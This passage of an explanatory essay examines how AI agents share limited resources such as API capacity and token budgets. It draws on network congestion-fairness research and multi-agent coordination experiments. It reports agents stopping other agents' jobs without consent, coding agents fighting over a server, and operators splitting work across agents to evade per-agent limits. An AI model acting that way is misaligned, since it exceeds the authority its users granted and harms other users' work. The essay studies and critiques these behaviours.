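| Worst case | As much as any existing use does | Too loose, because one rare but very harmful use would excuse every newcomer |
| Equivalent | As much as the existing algorithm would do in the same job | Too strict, because it preserves existing imbalances |
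| Symmetric | The equivalent limit or the harm that the affected traffic would do in return, whichever is larger | The best of the three |

*Fair-Aurora* (2026) applied the harm measure to Aurora, a program that uses reinforcement learning to control how fast it sends data. When Aurora shared a link with CUBIC, the standard algorithm in Linux, it achieved 9.5 times CUBIC's speed. A variant that responds more strongly to lost packets achieved 5.2 times CUBIC's speed, and its harm to CUBIC was 0.122, compared with 0.327 for another variant. A harm of 0.122 means that CUBIC lost only 12% of the speed it reached alone. The loss was small despite the large gap in speed, presumably because CUBIC had been leaving most of the link unused.

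The threshold works reasonably well for a single AI agent that joins an API. Suppose two booking scripts each make 40 calls a minute and a fare-watching script makes 20. All 100 calls get answers, so the scripts do each other no harm. If an AI agent replaces the fare watcher and makes 90 calls a minute, each booking script gets only about 24 answers. The harm is 0.41, and the agent fails all three versions of the test. But if a booking needs all 40 answers, the harm measured in completed bookings is 1. Ware and colleagues say the measure should suit the existing users.

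The threshold is harder to apply when many newcomers join at once. If ten AI agents join and each makes 20 calls a minute, none of them does more harm than an ordinary script would in its place, but together they ruin the bookings. The threshold compares ways of doing a job and does not limit how many users may do it. This is a serious gap for AI agents, which can cause harm simply by making requests easy enough for many more people to send. The threshold also permits a newcomer to flood an API that its existing users already flood.

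Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, report that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, now endorses the idea of comparing the harm a new algorithm causes with the harm established algorithms cause. The paper's new measure subtracts the loss that equal sharing would cause, such as 25% when a fourth user joins three others. This makes tests with different numbers of users comparable, but it treats the loss from added users as normal.

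Two of their results would also help in testing AI agents. A long transfer sometimes stayed slow after short competing transfers had ended, so a tester should keep measuring after the competing activity stops. They also built a tool that searches for the conditions in which a newcomer does the most harm. In 300 experiments, it found harm about as severe as a systematic sweep found in 3,500. A few tests under ordinary conditions could easily miss such cases.

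### One principal with many agents

An operator can get around a per-agent limit by splitting the work among several agents. Suppose the airline allows each agent 40 calls a minute, and the travel agency replaces A with three agents that make 30 calls each. All three obey the limit, and each makes fewer calls than B, but the API still receives 130 calls a minute, and B still gets only about 31 answers.

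In *Flow Rate Fairness*, Briscoe makes the same objection to sharing internet capacity equally among connections, because a user can gain by opening more connections or keeping them open longer. He compares this to calling food rations fair because the boxes are the same size, no matter how many each person gets.

Briscoe would instead add up the congestion that each person or company causes. On the fare API, 30 of 130 calls fail, or about 23%. The agency is responsible for about 21 of these failures (23% of its 90 calls) and B's company for about 9 (23% of its 40). These figures stay the same whether the agency divides its calls among three agents or 90. The airline could give each customer a monthly allowance of such failures and slow down those who exceed it. Polling at night, when the API has room for every call, would use none of the allowance.

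Such a limit has much the same effect as a congestion toll, but customers can keep a flat subscription, which Briscoe notes internet users prefer. Enforcing the limit requires knowing which agents belong to which principal. That is easy when a company's agents all use one API key, as the 11 coding agents did, but not when anyone can open another free account.

### One coordinator or many agents

Under prices and limits, each agent still makes its own plans. A coordinator, one agent that acts for all the users, could make a single plan instead. Paliskara and colleagues compared the two approaches in 77 scenarios across four environments. The first is the shared overnight token budget. In the second, agents try to get code changes tested and merged before a release. In the third, they book urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar, and in the fourth, they arrange group meals and trips.

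Each cell gives the result for Claude Opus 5, then for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Environment and measure | One coordinator | Separate agents that can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget: share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merging code: share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

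In the meal and trip scenarios, one user made an explicit request, such as to order only a side dish. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as separate agents did.

In one of the token scenarios, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and would need about 15 hours to finish. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, with almost every job unfinished. Someone has to stop most of the jobs early so that the rest can finish.

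Larger teams were less likely to do this. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen, and it fell even more steeply for Sonnet 5. In 96% of the runs with teams of sixteen built on GPT-5.6-terra, no agent acted during the last third of the run.

In the merging scenarios, the agents were busy but had no common order of priority. In pairs of changes that a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator.

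The clinic results are more mixed. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, separate GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded with 92.8% of patients and the coordinator with 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents' success rate fell to 56.9% and the coordinator's to 92.6%. Missing information does not explain every failure, because in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 agents missed when the facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

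Being able to send messages didn't help most models in the clinic. Opus 5 agents without a message channel succeeded with 81% of patients, compared with 69.5% for those that had one. All of them could read the same patient notes and calendar, which may have been enough without messages. In the token scenarios, however, agents that couldn't send messages achieved almost nothing.

### Leads, instructions and checks

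In the token scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues added a coordinator, an agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others. In some versions only the coordinator could change jobs, while in others it only gave advice. Every version raised the score, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. Teams of four and eight did even better without a coordinator when they were instructed to rank jobs strictly by value.

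That comparison somewhat favors the leads. Their instructions were to spend tokens where the tokens would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." With the leads' instructions, a coordinator might have done as well as they did.

Clear instructions sometimes made a lead unnecessary. When every agent in the merging scenarios knew the release manager's priorities, Opus 5 teams without a lead did about as well as teams with one, which reached 97% of the best achievable value. Sonnet 5 teams also had to be told to drop the last change. In the clinic, the best set of instructions told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to use facts they learned from other callers, and to book before ending the call. These instructions raised the success rate to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, compared with 84% and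 74% with the original coordinators.

The meal and trip scenarios needed a change to the platform itself. In nearly every run, someone sent the user's request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent received it in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies on runs that had failed.

| Remedy | Opus 5 runs that then succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that then succeeded |
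|---|---|---|
| None, just another attempt | 46% | 30% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47% | 29% |
| The platform blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73% | 62% |

A lead agent that hasn't read its messages is no better a coordinator than any other agent. The platform's check works even if an agent is inconsiderate, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whose request matters most.

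### Stopping other agents' jobs without consent

Runs in which GPT and Qwen agents stopped other agents' jobs scored higher, which is not surprising, since most of the jobs had to stop for any to finish. Sonnet 5 agents interfered in this way only about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. A coordinator also stops jobs, but it has been given authority over all of them.

The finding is weak evidence that agents should override each other. Interference requires some agent to act, and activity alone could explain part of the higher score. The experiment also ended after one night. Over a longer period, users might respond by having their agents guard their jobs or interfere with other agents first, as the coding agents did when they fought over a server.

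Stopping another agent's jobs without its consent may also do its user little harm. In the scenario with 92 jobs, a user called Rosa told her agent that her jobs could wait until Friday, so stopping them would hardly have harmed her, even if her agent had not agreed. But other agents could not know this unless hers told them. A rule that lets any agent release its own tokens, and lets a lead stop jobs after a short period for objections, would probably provide much of the benefit without letting every agent decide whose work to sacrifice.

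### Naming one agent responsible

Inaction can also be a problem when all the agents share one goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. A single agent based on Anthropic's Mythos Preview usually gave more weight to catching cases. With a manager agent and eight coding agents based on the same model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower.

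The main reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility. Each coder built its own part, and the teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. Across all five models, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. They explained much less when the task was to build a news recommender, where the gap for Mythos Preview was only three points. A model's behavior in one team is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

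Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

A lead agent could also help with joint side effects on a shared resource. If a company runs 30 agents on a public database, it could make one of them responsible for their total load and let it pause the others. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and all the agents in a team worked toward a shared goal. Their results don't show that agents from competing companies would accept a lead, or that the lead's principal would let it treat other companies' agents fairly.

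### Privacy, power and conflicting principals

Coordinating agents takes far more information than enforcing a rate limit. The airline can enforce a limit by counting each customer's calls, but the clinic's coordinator has to read every patient's symptoms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 report for the Australian government, warns that language models cannot reliably deal with several parties at once, because their training prepares them for a single user. A coordinator for rival travel companies might accidentally reveal one company's plans to another.

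The coordinator also has to decide whose work matters most, and users have a reason to mislead it. In the token scenarios, Rosa said that her jobs could wait. Under the strictest instructions, the lead had to reward this honesty with credit and explanations, but not with tokens. If the same users came back every night, they would probably learn to call everything urgent. A price discourages this, because exaggeration costs money, but it favors wealthy principals. Equal quotas require no claims about importance, but they give as many tokens to a routine check as to a medical emergency.

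Central control also concentrates power. Whoever runs the coordinator can favor their own jobs, and one mistake can affect every user. Even without that bias, the coordinators were far from perfect, as Sonnet 5's 32% on the token budget shows. Published priorities and a way to appeal would make abuse easier to detect, and both fit Ostrom's principles for managing a commons.

The available remedies depend on who governs the agents. The Australian report distinguishes three situations, and the table applies this distinction to shared resources, with examples and remedies.

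| Who governs the agents | Example | Available remedies |
|---|---|---|
| One organization | A company's coding agents on one API key | Limits, staggered starts, a lead or a full coordinator |
| Several organizations under shared rules | Customers of the airline's API | Prices, limits per customer, and a coordinator if all the customers trust it |
| No common authority | Crawlers on a small public website | Limits and blocks set by the site, and voluntary standards |

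*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a company may think it controls every agent in its system when a customer or supplier has started using one too. The company's lead has no authority over that agent, and the company's logs may not be enough to establish which agent caused a failure.

Even a simple limit is hard to enforce without a common authority. Until a website can link agents to the people or companies they act for, a company that reaches its limit can continue under another name. The report recommends that an identifiable party be answerable for every agent, and it lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.
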